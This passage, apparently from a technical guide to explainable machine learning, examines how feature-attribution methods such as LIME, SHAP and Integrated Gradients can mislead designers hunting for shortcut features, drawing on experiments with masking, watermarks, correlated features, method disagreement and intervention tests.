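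One remedy is to use the training data as well as the model. A method called *Pattern* scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. In the X-ray example, this gives 1 for the lung and 0 for the corner. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to models whose behaviour varies from input to input. Its method, *PatternLocal*, starts with a simple linear explanation such as LIME's, then measures how each feature varies with that explanation's output among similar training examples. In one test, the label depended on how two features interacted, and a third feature only helped to cancel noise. LIME, Kernel SHAP and gradients all gave the third feature a substantial score, while PatternLocal gave it almost none. PatternLocal needs enough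 similar training examples, and it works best when images line up, as medical scans often do.

*cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that two features can each look uninformative and still matter together, so designers should not dismiss every feature that has no association with the label on its own. Suppose hospital A tags only its ill patients, hospital B tags only its healthy ones, and each hospital has equal numbers of both. The tag is then equally common among ill and healthy patients overall, but a model that can recognise the hospital could use the tag as a perfect shortcut.

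### When masking itself changes the prediction

Masking can also produce a positive attribution for a feature that the model does not use. LIME and SHAP estimate what a feature contributes by removing it, but a model may react to whatever replaces it. Suppose a model has learned that X-rays with a black corner usually come from healthy patients. If LIME blacks out a tag in the corner, the score for illness falls and the tag gets a positive attribution, even if the model ignores the tag itself.

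Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this kind of distortion *missingness bias*. They blacked out small square patches in photographs and ran ResNet-50 on the results. ResNet-50 is a widely used convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image. As they removed more patches, it predicted "crossword puzzle", "maze" or "carton" more often. Once a quarter of the image was missing, most of its predictions had little to do with the original object. Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first.

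They then ran LIME on the network with eight different masking colours. The patches that LIME ranked highest for one colour agreed with those for another only slightly better than randomly chosen patches would. Removing LIME's top patches also changed the network's answers about as fast as removing random ones. A designer could therefore get a different list of suspected shortcuts by changing the masking colour.

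The problem was much smaller for a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and can process the image without some of them. Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blacked out also helped, but the attributions then apply to the retrained network rather than the original.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found the same bias in medical images, text and tables. One model correctly recognised a brain tumour, but answered "healthy" after the researchers masked irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible. To measure the bias, they compare how often the model gives each answer with and without masking:

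bias = Σ p′(k) · ln[ p′(k) / p(k) ]

where p(k) is the share of clean inputs that the model assigns to class k, and p′(k) is the share of masked inputs. If a model calls half of the clean scans healthy but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.9 · ln(1.8) + 0.1 · ln(0.2), or about 0.37. It is zero if the shares are the same. A designer can calculate this without suspecting any particular feature, although a low value is not conclusive, because individual predictions can change in opposite directions and leave the shares the same.

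Sridhar and colleagues' correction, *MCal*, replaces the model's class scores z for a masked input with Wz + b. It fits W and b so that the corrected predictions match the model's predictions on the clean inputs as closely as possible. MCal often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining did, and it improved LIME's and SHAP's rankings on brain scans. It needs access to the model's scores and can overfit when there are many classes.

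### A watermark that carried no information

Some methods that mask nothing still highlight features for the wrong reasons. The most direct evidence comes from *Feature salience*, in which Clark, Oliveira and colleagues made three datasets from 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They added a translucent watermark to 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs in the *confounded* dataset, to half of each in the *balanced* dataset, and to none in the third. They trained convolutional networks on each dataset, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points, and tested them on held-out photographs from all three. The table shows the average AUC.

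| Training data | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested on no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded networks' AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, which shows that they relied on it. The balanced networks did equally well on all three test sets, so the watermark was not a shortcut for them. If attributions showed what a network had learned, the watermark should have received much more attribution in the confounded networks than in the balanced ones.

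To check this, Clark and colleagues made two copies of each test photograph, one with the watermark and one without, and calculated

relative importance = average attribution per watermark pixel / average attribution per pixel in the whole image

ignoring the signs of the attributions. A value of 2 means that the watermark's pixels received twice the average. The researchers used Integrated Gradients, two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), Gradient SHAP, which estimates SHAP values from gradients, and Deconvolution, a relative of Guided Backprop. The table shows the averages for cat photographs with the watermark.

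| Method | Confounded networks | Balanced networks | Networks trained without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP, epsilon version | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP, alpha-beta version | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

For the same photographs without the watermark, the values were between 0.99 and 1.24. A simple edge-detection filter, which does not use any network, gave the watermark a value of 1.79.

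The researchers summarised these results with R², the share of the variation in relative importance that a factor explains. The presence or absence of a watermark in the test photograph explained 45–67% of the variation, depending on the method, while the network's group (confounded or balanced) explained only 2–3%. A designer who saw a value of 1.8 from Integrated Gradients would have little idea whether the network relied on the watermark.

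The 2–3% figure excludes the networks trained without watermarks. With all three groups included, training explained 8–31% of the variation, so it did affect the heatmaps. But the effect would mislead a designer, because the watermark received the most attribution in the networks trained without it.

Clark and colleagues compared the results with five hypotheses about what attracts attribution:

| Hypothesis | Expected result | Actual result |
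|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | Much higher values for the confounded networks | Only slightly higher than for the balanced networks, and lower than for those trained without watermarks |
| Suppression | Much higher values for the balanced networks than for those trained without watermarks | Lower |
| Novelty | High values only for the networks trained without watermarks | Highest there, but high for all three |
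| Salience | High values for all three, with small differences between them | High for all three, with a small difference between confounded and balanced |
| None of these, or a mixture | No single pattern | Possible |

Suppression was a reasonable hypothesis because the watermark can cover part of the animal, and a network might learn to recognise the watermark and subtract it. Salience means that a feature stands out in the image, for example because it is bright or has sharp edges. Salience fits best because it is the only one of the first four hypotheses that predicts high values in all three groups. But it does not explain why the networks trained without watermarks had the highest values, and the researchers accept that novelty and informativeness may also contribute.

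Some of the methods, however, seem to respond to large input numbers more than to what stands out to a person. The researchers repeated the experiment with the colour scale reversed, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures showed the same things and the networks were just as accurate, but the watermark now lowered the relative importance for Gradient SHAP and the epsilon version of LRP, and for Integrated Gradients in the confounded and balanced networks. This is to be expected of Integrated Gradients, because it multiplies the average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, which was zero. Deconvolution and the alpha-beta version of LRP still highlighted the watermark, which suggests that they respond more to edges.

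A second experiment changed the lightness of whole pictures, using 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. In the confounded dataset, the researchers darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles. In the balanced dataset, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. The confounded networks relied on lightness even more than the earlier ones had relied on the watermark, and their AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on the balanced data.

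The researchers represented each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation, and measured how much of the attribution went to lightness. For four of the five methods, lightness received more attribution in brighter pictures and less in darker ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness extra attribution in both darkened and lightened pictures, but only for the confounded networks, as a designer would want. It had no such advantage with the watermark, so this result is not a strong reason to prefer it.

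### How far the criticism reaches

These experiments show that a highlighted watermark is weak evidence of a shortcut, at least for these methods with their default settings. They used small convolutional networks, and a different baseline might have changed some results. They did not test LIME, or SHAP on tabular data. When SHAP measures each column against background data, a column does not get a high attribution just because its values are large, but suppressors and missingness bias can still affect both LIME and SHAP.

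The researchers may also have lost useful information when they summarised the heatmaps. They averaged the absolute values of the pixels' attributions, so positive and negative values within the watermark could not cancel out.

Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, kept the signs and got more encouraging results. They trained networks to tell horses from zebras after adding watermarks to different shares of the zebra photographs. They divided each test photograph into named parts, such as the eyes, mane and watermark, averaged the LRP scores within each part, and ranked the parts by the size of the average. They tested every network on the same photographs, all with watermarks, so salience could not explain any difference between the networks.

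The watermark's rank rose as it became more common in training. It was clearly influential once 15% of the zebras had it, although the networks' accuracy remained fairly stable until more than 25% did. So LRP can reveal something about what a network has learned. But the researchers had included the watermark in their list of parts, and they did not train any networks on data where it was equally common on horses and zebras. The results therefore do not show that keeping the signs would distinguish a shortcut from a harmless watermark. They do suggest comparing heatmaps from several networks on the same images, because a single heatmap may mostly reflect the image.

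This criticism does not undermine the horse-tag finding by Lapuschkin and colleagues, because the finding did not depend on the heatmaps alone. Cutting out the tag or pasting it in changed the Fisher vector classifier's predictions, so the classifier used the tag. The tag helped identify horses within that collection, but a classifier that relies on it is likely to miss horses in photographs from other sources.

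## How often do attribution methods disagree, and why?

A designer who runs two attribution methods on the same prediction will often get different lists of suspect features. One method may be unreliable, but often both lists are correct because the methods measure different things. The designer needs to know which is the case before removing any features.

### Measuring disagreement

In the founding study, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists from three American companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 (84%) had often found that the methods disagreed. The researchers recruited through mailing lists for explainable machine learning, so the figures may be lower among data scientists in general.

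Nearly all the interviewees thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, because a LIME weight and a SHAP value are on different scales. They looked at which features came top (usually the first five to ten), in what order, and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures that compare the top k features of two explanations:

- *Feature agreement* is the share of the top k that both lists contain.
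- *Rank agreement* is the share that both lists contain in the same position.
- *Sign agreement* is the share that both lists contain with the same sign.
- *Signed rank agreement* requires the same position and the same sign.

Two other measures compare the order of any chosen set of features. *Rank correlation* is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, and *pairwise rank agreement* is the share of feature pairs that are in the same order in both lists.

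Suppose two methods explain why a model predicted pneumonia for one patient:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oxygen level (+) | Oxygen level (+) |
| 2 | Patient number (+) | Temperature (+) |
| 3 | Age (−) | Age (+) |
| 4 | Temperature (+) | Heart rate (+) |
| 5 | Heart rate (+) | Patient number (+) |

With k = 4, the lists share oxygen level, age and temperature, so feature agreement is 3/4. Oxygen level and age hold the same position in both lists, so rank agreement is 2/4. Oxygen level and temperature have the same sign in both lists, so sign agreement is also 2/4. Only oxygen level matches in both position and sign, so signed rank agreement is 1/4. Over all five features, the rank correlation is 0.3 and pairwise rank agreement is 6/10.

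The patient number is second on one list and last on the other. This difference matters most to a designer looking for leakage, but none of these scores shows it. Rank agreement is also very strict, because it would be zero if one list were the other with every feature moved down a place. Krishna and colleagues found more agreement when they gave partial credit for nearby positions.

### Tables, text and images

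They applied the measures to six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Two of their four datasets were tables. COMPAS has seven columns about criminal defendants, and the label is whether a commercial algorithm rated the defendant a high risk for reoffending. German Credit has 20 columns about loan applicants. The other two datasets contained photographs and news sentences sorted by topic.

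For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants, meaning that they ranked the columns in roughly opposite orders. Feature agreement was higher, but this is weak evidence that the methods agree, because the researchers compared the top five of seven columns, and two random lists of five would share 71% of their columns on average.

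Disagreement was worse for text. The researchers compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence. Rank agreement was under 0.1 for most pairs of methods, so typically at most one word was in the same position on both lists. That agreement was still above the roughly 0.02 expected by chance in a 44-word sentence. Feature agreement was higher, at 0.61 between the gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input, compared with 0.25 by chance.

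For photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when the features were patches of the image. Their rank correlation was 0.90, and they shared 95% of their top patches. The text results cover all six methods, but this comparison covers only two, both of which work by hiding patches. People had also drawn the patches by outlining objects in the photographs, so a picture of one or two objects had few patches to rank. For these reasons, the close agreement does not show that image models are easier to explain.

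Attribution methods still disagree on newer models. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, compared SHAP and LIME rankings for a combination of several models. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features but ordered those eight quite differently, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.43, which is not significantly different from zero for so few features. LIME's top feature, whether the borrower owned a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP, so a designer who inspected only SHAP's top ten would have missed it.

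### How people choose between two explanations

Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people to compare pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. Twelve of them had also taken part in the interviews, so the two studies together involved 38 people, although the paper's introduction describes the 25 as another set of data scientists.

Each participant saw five pairs of explanations, and in 68% of their answers, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. This figure is hard to interpret because the main text describes the pairs as chosen for high disagreement, while the appendix describes them as chosen for the highest rank correlation.

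When participants saw a disagreement between explanations, they chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option and gradient times input in 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how new it was. Another 32% were that the chosen explanation better matched the participant's intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

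Choosing between explanations by intuition is particularly risky when looking for shortcuts. If one explanation highlights the lungs and the other a hospital tag, the first fits a doctor's expectations better, but the second would reveal the problem.

Fourteen of the study's participants had encountered disagreements between explanations in their own work. To resolve them, seven followed personal preferences and two used a measure of how faithfully the explanation matched the model, while five had no clear approach. The study's best-known figure, that 86% of respondents relied on ad hoc rules or did not know how to resolve disagreements, refers to 12 of these 14 people. The sample is too small for a precise percentage, but it suggests that many practitioners had no good way to choose.

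### Slopes and contributions

Some methods report how steeply the score changes with a feature, while others report how much the feature contributed to this particular score. Take a model with the formula

f = 2a + b

where a and b are two unrelated columns, each with a standard deviation of 1. In the row to be explained, a is 0.1 above its average and b is 3 above.

For a numeric column, LIME can draw new values at random and fit a straight line to the model's scores. Patel (2026) points out in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that the weights are then slopes per standard deviation of the training data. Here they are 2 for a and 1 for b, so LIME ranks a first. These weights would be the same for every other row.

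The SHAP value of a column in a linear model is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average:

φⱼ = wⱼ · (xⱼ − average of xⱼ)

This gives 2 · 0.1 = 0.2 for a and 1 · 3 = 3 for b, so SHAP ranks b first. Both methods describe the model correctly.

If the designer wants to know which column drove this prediction, the answer is b, because setting b to its average would lower the score by 3, while doing the same to a would lower it by only 0.2. But the slope of a matters if the data may change. At a new hospital where a is typically 5 higher, scores would typically be 10 higher. A spurious column with a steep slope can therefore be worth deleting even if it contributes little to the predictions the designer has examined.

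Looking at more rows often reduces the disagreement. In a linear model, the average size of a column's SHAP values depends on the column's weight and how much its values vary. Since a and b vary equally, SHAP would also rank a first over the whole dataset if their distributions had the same shape.

This distinction explains some of the COMPAS results. The gradient and SmoothGrad, which both report slopes, agreed strongly. So did Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input, which both use the input's value as well as the slope. Pairs with one method from each group disagreed more. Sarpong and Commey argue that it would be strange for methods that compute different quantities to agree. They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then comparing how the methods treat absent features.

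Two methods that both estimate slopes can disagree if the model is curved. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats eight methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, as simple approximations of a model. These approximations differ in the area they cover and in how they measure error. For example, if a model's score rises and then levels off, the gradient on the flat part is zero, but a line fitted over a wider area that includes the rise slopes upwards.

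Signs can differ too. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, show four explanations of one prediction of diabetes by a neural network:

| Method | Features that stand out |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Family history (+) |
| SHAP | Glucose (+), body mass index (−) |
| LIME | Glucose (+), body mass index (+), insulin (−) |
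| Integrated Gradients | Glucose (+), body mass index (+), blood pressure (−) |

SHAP and LIME give body mass index opposite signs. This could happen if a higher index raises the network's score but this patient's index is below average. The slope would then be positive and the contribution negative, and a designer would be wrong to conclude from the minus sign that the network treats a high index as protective.

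### Correlated features

Attribution methods also disagree about features that carry the same information. Suppose a model's score equals feature a, and the model ignores another feature, b, that is an exact copy of a. Both features are 1 in the row to be explained, and each has an average of 0.

*Marginal SHAP*, the usual version, fills in an absent column with values from the background data, regardless of the columns that are present. *Conditional SHAP* uses values that are typical given the present columns. If only b is present, marginal SHAP fills in a with values that average 0, while conditional SHAP fills in 1, because the value of b implies that a is 1.

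| Columns present | Score under marginal SHAP | Score under conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only a | 1 | 1 |
| Only b | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under marginal SHAP, adding a always raises the score by 1 and adding b never changes it, so a gets 1 and b gets 0. Under conditional SHAP, whichever column comes first raises the score by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.5 over the two orders. An inexact copy also gets credit. If the columns are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, a gets 0.6 and b gets 0.4.

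The choice affects which columns a designer deletes. Conditional SHAP could lead a designer to delete b, which would not change this model's predictions. Marginal SHAP correctly identifies a as the column the model uses, but its score of zero for b doesn't show that a retrained model could use b as a proxy. Marginal SHAP is therefore the better choice for finding what the present model uses, while conditional SHAP or a simple table of correlations is more useful for finding other columns that might have to be deleted at the same time.

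Each version also has a technical weakness. Conditional SHAP has to estimate which values are typical, and errors in that estimate affect the attributions. Marginal SHAP tests the model on combinations of values that may not exist. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) describes a loan model with columns for age and life stage, in which everybody aged 35 is "middle". To explain the rejection of a 35-year-old, Kernel SHAP also runs the model on the combination of 35 and "older". Kernel SHAP gives life stage the highest attribution, 0.23.

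RelShap, the researchers' own version of SHAP, rules out impossible combinations and fills in the matching life stage when age is present. For the same applicant, it gives life stage an attribution of exactly zero and ranks age first. Random sampling cannot explain the difference, because the researchers computed both results from every combination of features.

Lee and colleagues consider Kernel SHAP's result an artifact, but it is useful to someone choosing columns to delete. Marginal SHAP gives zero to any column that the model ignores, so a score of 0.23 means that the model responds to life stage for at least some combinations of input values. Some of those combinations may be impossible, and the model's response to them would never affect a real applicant. RelShap better describes which information about an applicant mattered, but its zero does not mean that the model ignores the life-stage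 column.

### Baselines, random sampling and binning

Even without correlated features, a method's settings can reverse its ranking. If both columns in the f = 2a + b example average 10, the row has a = 10.1 and b = 13. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero then multiplies each slope by the column's full value, which puts a first again. By default, LIME's standard software divides each numeric column into four bins with equal numbers of rows, so its weight for a column compares the row's own bin with the other three.

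| Method and setting | Score for a | Score for b |
|---|---|---|
| LIME without bins | 2 | 1 |
| LIME with its default bins | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| SHAP with the training data as background | 0.2 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero | 20.2 | 13 |

The second row assumes both columns follow a bell curve. Switching on the bins makes LIME rank b first, as SHAP does, although the model and the data row are the same. A designer who compares two methods without checking these settings may therefore mistake a difference in settings for a difference between the methods.

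Binning can also make a shortcut harder to detect. In the KDD Cup data, the 254 patients with patient numbers below 20,000 had a very high rate of cancer. Splitting the 1,712 patients into four equal-sized bins would group these 254 with 174 others, which would make the patient number look less suspicious.

Attributions can also disagree by chance. LIME and Kernel SHAP usually work from a random sample of altered inputs, so running either twice gives slightly different scores. Patel measured this with a random forest that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. He explained the same 120 predictions several times with each method and recorded how much the attribution for age changed.

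The typical change was 0.09% of an explanation's total for Kernel SHAP and 0.44% for LIME. Both methods usually ranked the columns in almost the same order from one run to the next, with median rank correlations of 0.997 for Kernel SHAP and 0.944 for LIME. LIME was clearly noisier, but it scored only 5,000 altered rows per explanation, whereas Kernel SHAP scored up to 60,000 (1,500 combinations of columns, each tested against 40 background rows).

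Without retraining the forest, Patel then gave it data in which each person's age was replaced with the midpoint of a bin. For each way of forming the bins, the table shows the typical change in the attribution for age, divided by the typical change from rerunning the attribution method on unaltered data.

| Bins | Kernel SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of equal width | 59 | 3.2 |
| 5 of equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 |
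| 10 of equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3 with equal numbers of people | 17 | 1.2 |
| 5 with equal numbers of people | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 10 with equal numbers of people | 2.4 | 0.1 |

A value above 1 means that binning had a larger effect than chance. Kernel SHAP exceeded 1 every time, but LIME exceeded it only in the two cases with three bins. The value of 59 is so high mainly because Kernel SHAP's random variation was very small, and the actual change was about two percentage points of predicted probability.

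Patel suggests several reasons for the difference. SHAP values must add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, so any change in the prediction has to appear in some feature's score, while LIME can absorb it in the constant term of its linear fit. LIME also fits a straight line across the steps that binning creates, which may smooth them out. Patel notes that a method that always returned the same scores would be perfectly stable but useless, and LIME's apparent stability is therefore not a reason to trust it more.

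For a designer looking for features that may be spurious, the most useful result is that binning barely changed the order of the columns. The median rank correlation with the original order never fell below 0.979, and the top three columns were typically the same. This result comes from one column of one dataset, but it suggests that neither noise nor modest changes in binning will usually explain why a feature ranks first under one method and eleventh under another. A designer can check by running each method a few times with different random seeds. If the feature's rank changes as much between runs as between methods, the disagreement is no reason to keep or delete the feature.

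### Pixels, patches and columns

Two methods can also appear to disagree because they distribute scores differently within the same feature. Suppose a hospital tag consists of four pixels. One method gives them scores of 4, 0, 4 and 0, and another gives them 0, 4, 0 and 4. The methods disagree on every pixel, but both give the tag a total of 8.

Krishna and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP on image patches, but only 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on pixels. The difference in unit size is probably part of the reason, but the methods also differed, and SmoothGrad measures slopes while Integrated Gradients measures contributions. A fairer test would add up the pixel scores within each patch and then compare all the methods.

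The same issue arises in tabular data. Many models need each category in a separate yes-or-no column. In Patel's data, this turned 12 columns into 106, and occupation alone would have had 15 scores. Patel avoided the problem by having both methods treat occupation as a single feature.

It is best to compare attribution methods on whole features that the designer could delete, such as a tag in an image, rather than on individual pixels. Positive and negative scores within a patch can cancel out, so it also helps to compare totals of the absolute scores.

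### When equally accurate models get different explanations

Explanations can also differ when the method stays the same and the model changes. If one method gives different explanations for two equally accurate models, both explanations may be right, because the models may use different features. Researchers call a group of models that perform almost equally well on the same task a *Rashomon set*.

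*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared the SHAP values of four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, using only inputs for which all five models predicted the same class. The rank correlation between two models' SHAP values was below 0.5 in 35.4% of comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

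The differences often affected the features a designer would look at first. XGBoost, a tree model, and the logistic regression made the same predictions for 200 people in the census data, but their top three features differed for 99.5% of them. XGBoost relied mostly on marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression relied on education, sex and age. An auditor who saw only XGBoost's explanations would have had less reason to worry about the sex feature.

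A further experiment included neural networks:

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.83 | 6.7% |
| Two tree models | 0.72 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.55 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.53 | 40.1% |
| Linear and neural | 0.51 | 46.9% |
| Tree and neural | 0.51 | 48.8% |

Thackshanaramana argues that the type of model causes the differences. Even with more data, a linear model cannot represent an interaction, such as education mattering more for people with more experience, so it spreads the effect over separate columns.

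The explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not rule out other causes. The main study used TreeSHAP for the tree models and Kernel SHAP for the logistic regression, so the estimation method changed along with the model type. A repeat of the comparison with LIME on five datasets found a gap of only 0.08 between the two kinds of pair, compared with 0.26 under SHAP. Two models also counted as making the same prediction if they chose the same class, even if one gave a probability of 0.51 and the other 0.99. Such different scores would naturally have different explanations.

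In a test that he considers decisive, he trained XGBoost twice on the same data with different random seeds, and the explanations matched perfectly. Another weakness is that XGBoost does no random sampling under its default settings, so he had probably trained the same model twice. The result does not show that explanations usually stay the same after retraining.

Attributions can differ between neural networks that vary only in the randomness of their training. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained groups of 100 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the training data, or the units temporarily switched off during training. They compared the attributions of accurate networks that predicted the same class, using four methods. On tabular data, changing the starting weights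 generally led to the least overlap in the top features. On images, the three kinds of randomness had more similar effects.

*Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) also found low agreement. For two types of scene-understanding model, it measured how consistently models with similar accuracy ranked all their features, on a scale from 0 to 1. One type scored 0.32 and the other 0.07.

Correlated features may account for some of this disagreement. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025), models trained with different settings agreed on about 99% of predictions, but the top-50 gene lists from the two extremes of the settings shared only about 34 genes under LIME and 35 under SHAP. If two genes carry overlapping information, a model can put most of its weight on either one with little effect on its predictions. Each explanation would then be correct for its own model, and a gene's absence from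 one list would not be evidence that it is unrelated to the disease.

A designer should compare the models when they differ in this way, since one of them may not have learned the shortcut. If one X-ray model has a high attribution for the tag and an equally accurate one does not, the second may be the better choice, if an intervention confirms the difference. But the designer has to examine the exact model that will be used, because a model from a later training run may rely on the tag even if the attributions for an earlier one showed no sign of it.

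Agreement measures can also make two models look more alike than they are. Rawal and colleagues point out that measures based on order and sign ignore how much more important one feature is than another. For example, a model with weights of 0.51 for the tag and 0.49 for the lungs would agree perfectly with one with weights of 0.99 and 0.01, although the second depends far more on the tag.

### What agreement shows

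When several attribution methods agree that a feature matters, it is less likely to rank highly just because of one method's random sample or weighting. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing TreeSHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME, gives some support for running several methods and trusting what they agree on. Its case studies treat agreement across methods as the most informative result, and disagreement as a possible sign of interactions, sparse data or unstable behaviour.

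But methods that share an assumption can make the same mistake. If LIME and Kernel SHAP both black out patches, missingness bias can lead both to highlight a tag that the model ignores. They can also agree in crediting a suppressor. In controlled tests by Lee and colleagues, Kernel SHAP, conditional SHAP and another version, ManifoldShap, all failed to identify the feature that mattered most.

An adversary can even exploit an assumption that attribution methods share. Patel describes earlier work in which an adversary hid a model's bias from both LIME and SHAP. Both methods test a model on unrealistic inputs, so the adversary can build a model that recognises such inputs and behaves fairly on them, while remaining biased for real people. Both explanations would then make the model look harmless.

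Another mistake is to treat agreement between methods as evidence that a feature is legitimate. *AGRI-Fidelity* (2026), a paper on detecting poultry disease from sound, warns that several methods can give high attributions to constant background noise, making it look like a robust feature. That agreement would help a designer looking for shortcuts by identifying the noise as something to test, but it wouldn't show that the noise has anything to do with the disease.

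Combining the methods' rankings does not solve these problems. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* warns that averaging two conflicting rankings produces a third that neither method supports. In the f = 2a + b example, an average of LIME's slopes and SHAP's contributions would describe neither how steeply the score changes nor what drove the prediction. Voting has a similar flaw. If three methods that black out patches highlight the tag and a fourth that works differently does not, the three votes may all reflect the model's reaction to black patches.

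## How is a suspicion tested before a feature is removed?

An attribution gives a designer a hypothesis about what a model relies on. To test it, she changes only the suspected feature and compares the model's outputs before and after. This also settles most disagreements between attribution methods. If LIME highlights a hospital's tag and Integrated Gradients does not, she can paint out the tag in a few hundred X-rays. If the scores for illness fall much more than they do after similar edits elsewhere in the images, the model uses the tag.

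She can settle some disagreements only by deciding which change interests her. For the earlier model f = 2a + b, setting each column to its average supports SHAP's ranking of b first, while raising each column by 1 supports LIME's ranking of a first.

### Removing, inserting and swapping a cue

The simplest test is to remove the cue from inputs that contain it, but this can miss a shortcut when the model has plenty of other evidence. For example, an X-ray with a large opacity might score 0.99 with a tag and 0.97 without it. A more revealing test in such cases is to insert the tag into untagged X-rays of healthy patients and count how many the model then classifies as ill. Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score measures this. Lapuschkin and colleagues checked the horse tag by both removing and inserting it. A third option is to swap cues between classes, which leaves no hole in either image.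 DeGrave and colleagues did this with the markers on X-rays.

Editing an image to remove a suspected cue also changes other things about the image, so each test needs a control. Suppose painting out the tag lowers the average score from 0.80 to 0.45, while painting out a random patch of the same size lowers it to 0.75. The control edit lowers the score by 0.05, so the tag accounts for about 0.30 of the 0.35 drop.

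A random patch is a rough control because it may cover an uninformative part of the image or leave a different kind of edge than removing the cue does. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of image classifiers, uses a closer control called a sham edit, which applies the same editing software to the same region but keeps the cue. Any change in the output then comes from the editing itself.

*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) builds the control into its measure of how much a model that answers questions about images relies on a cue:

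reliance = error rate after a misleading edit − error rate after a matched control edit

In the test for reliance on written text, for example, the misleading edit pastes in the name of an object that is absent from the image, and the control edit pastes in the name of one that is present. If a model is wrong 40% of the time after the misleading edit and 10% after the control, its reliance is the difference, 0.30. Another test erases an object but leaves the things that usually appear with it. In two models, placebo edits shifted the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did, so the editing itself explained little of the effect.

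### When the edited input looks unnatural

Without a control, missingness bias can make almost any feature look important. In one of Jain and colleagues' examples, ResNet-50 stopped recognising a flatworm no matter which patches of the photograph they blacked out. Someone who blacked out only the suspected patches would have concluded that the network depended on them.

Text has the same problem. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) removed random words from film reviews and compared ways of filling the gaps. Replacing the words' internal representations with zeros left BERT's accuracy up to 10 percentage points lower than replacing the words with BERT's own placeholder for a hidden word.

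One remedy is to fill the gap with something plausible, such as the background behind the tag. Sridhar and colleagues warn that realistic replacements can introduce their own artifacts, so it is sensible to repeat the test with a second kind of filling. In a table, a realistic edit may have to change several columns at once. For example, changing a patient's age may also require changing the life stage, and the test then measures the effect of both.

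### UNMASK: testing cues in text

To remove a cue from a text, a designer usually has to reword the text without changing its correct label. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this rewording with language models. In its main task, a classifier decides whether one sentence, the premise, implies a second, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Classifiers often treat words shared by the two sentences as a sign of implication and words like "never" as a sign of contradiction.

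UNMASK uses GPT-4o rather than attributions to find suspect patterns. GPT-4o reads examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each with a line of code that detects it. A statistical filter then keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. In this task, the filter reduced 625 proposals to ten. The tests that follow would work just as well on suspects from a SHAP or LIME ranking.

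The first is a screening test. It checks whether the classifier gives the cue's label too often to texts that contain the cue but have a different correct label. Suppose there are 200 such texts and the classifier gives 60 of them the cue's label, compared with 80 of 800 texts without the cue. The rates are 30% and 10%, and the rate for all 1,000 texts is 14%. The test statistic is

z = (0.30 − 0.10) / √[0.14 · 0.86 · (1/200 + 1/800)] ≈ 7.3

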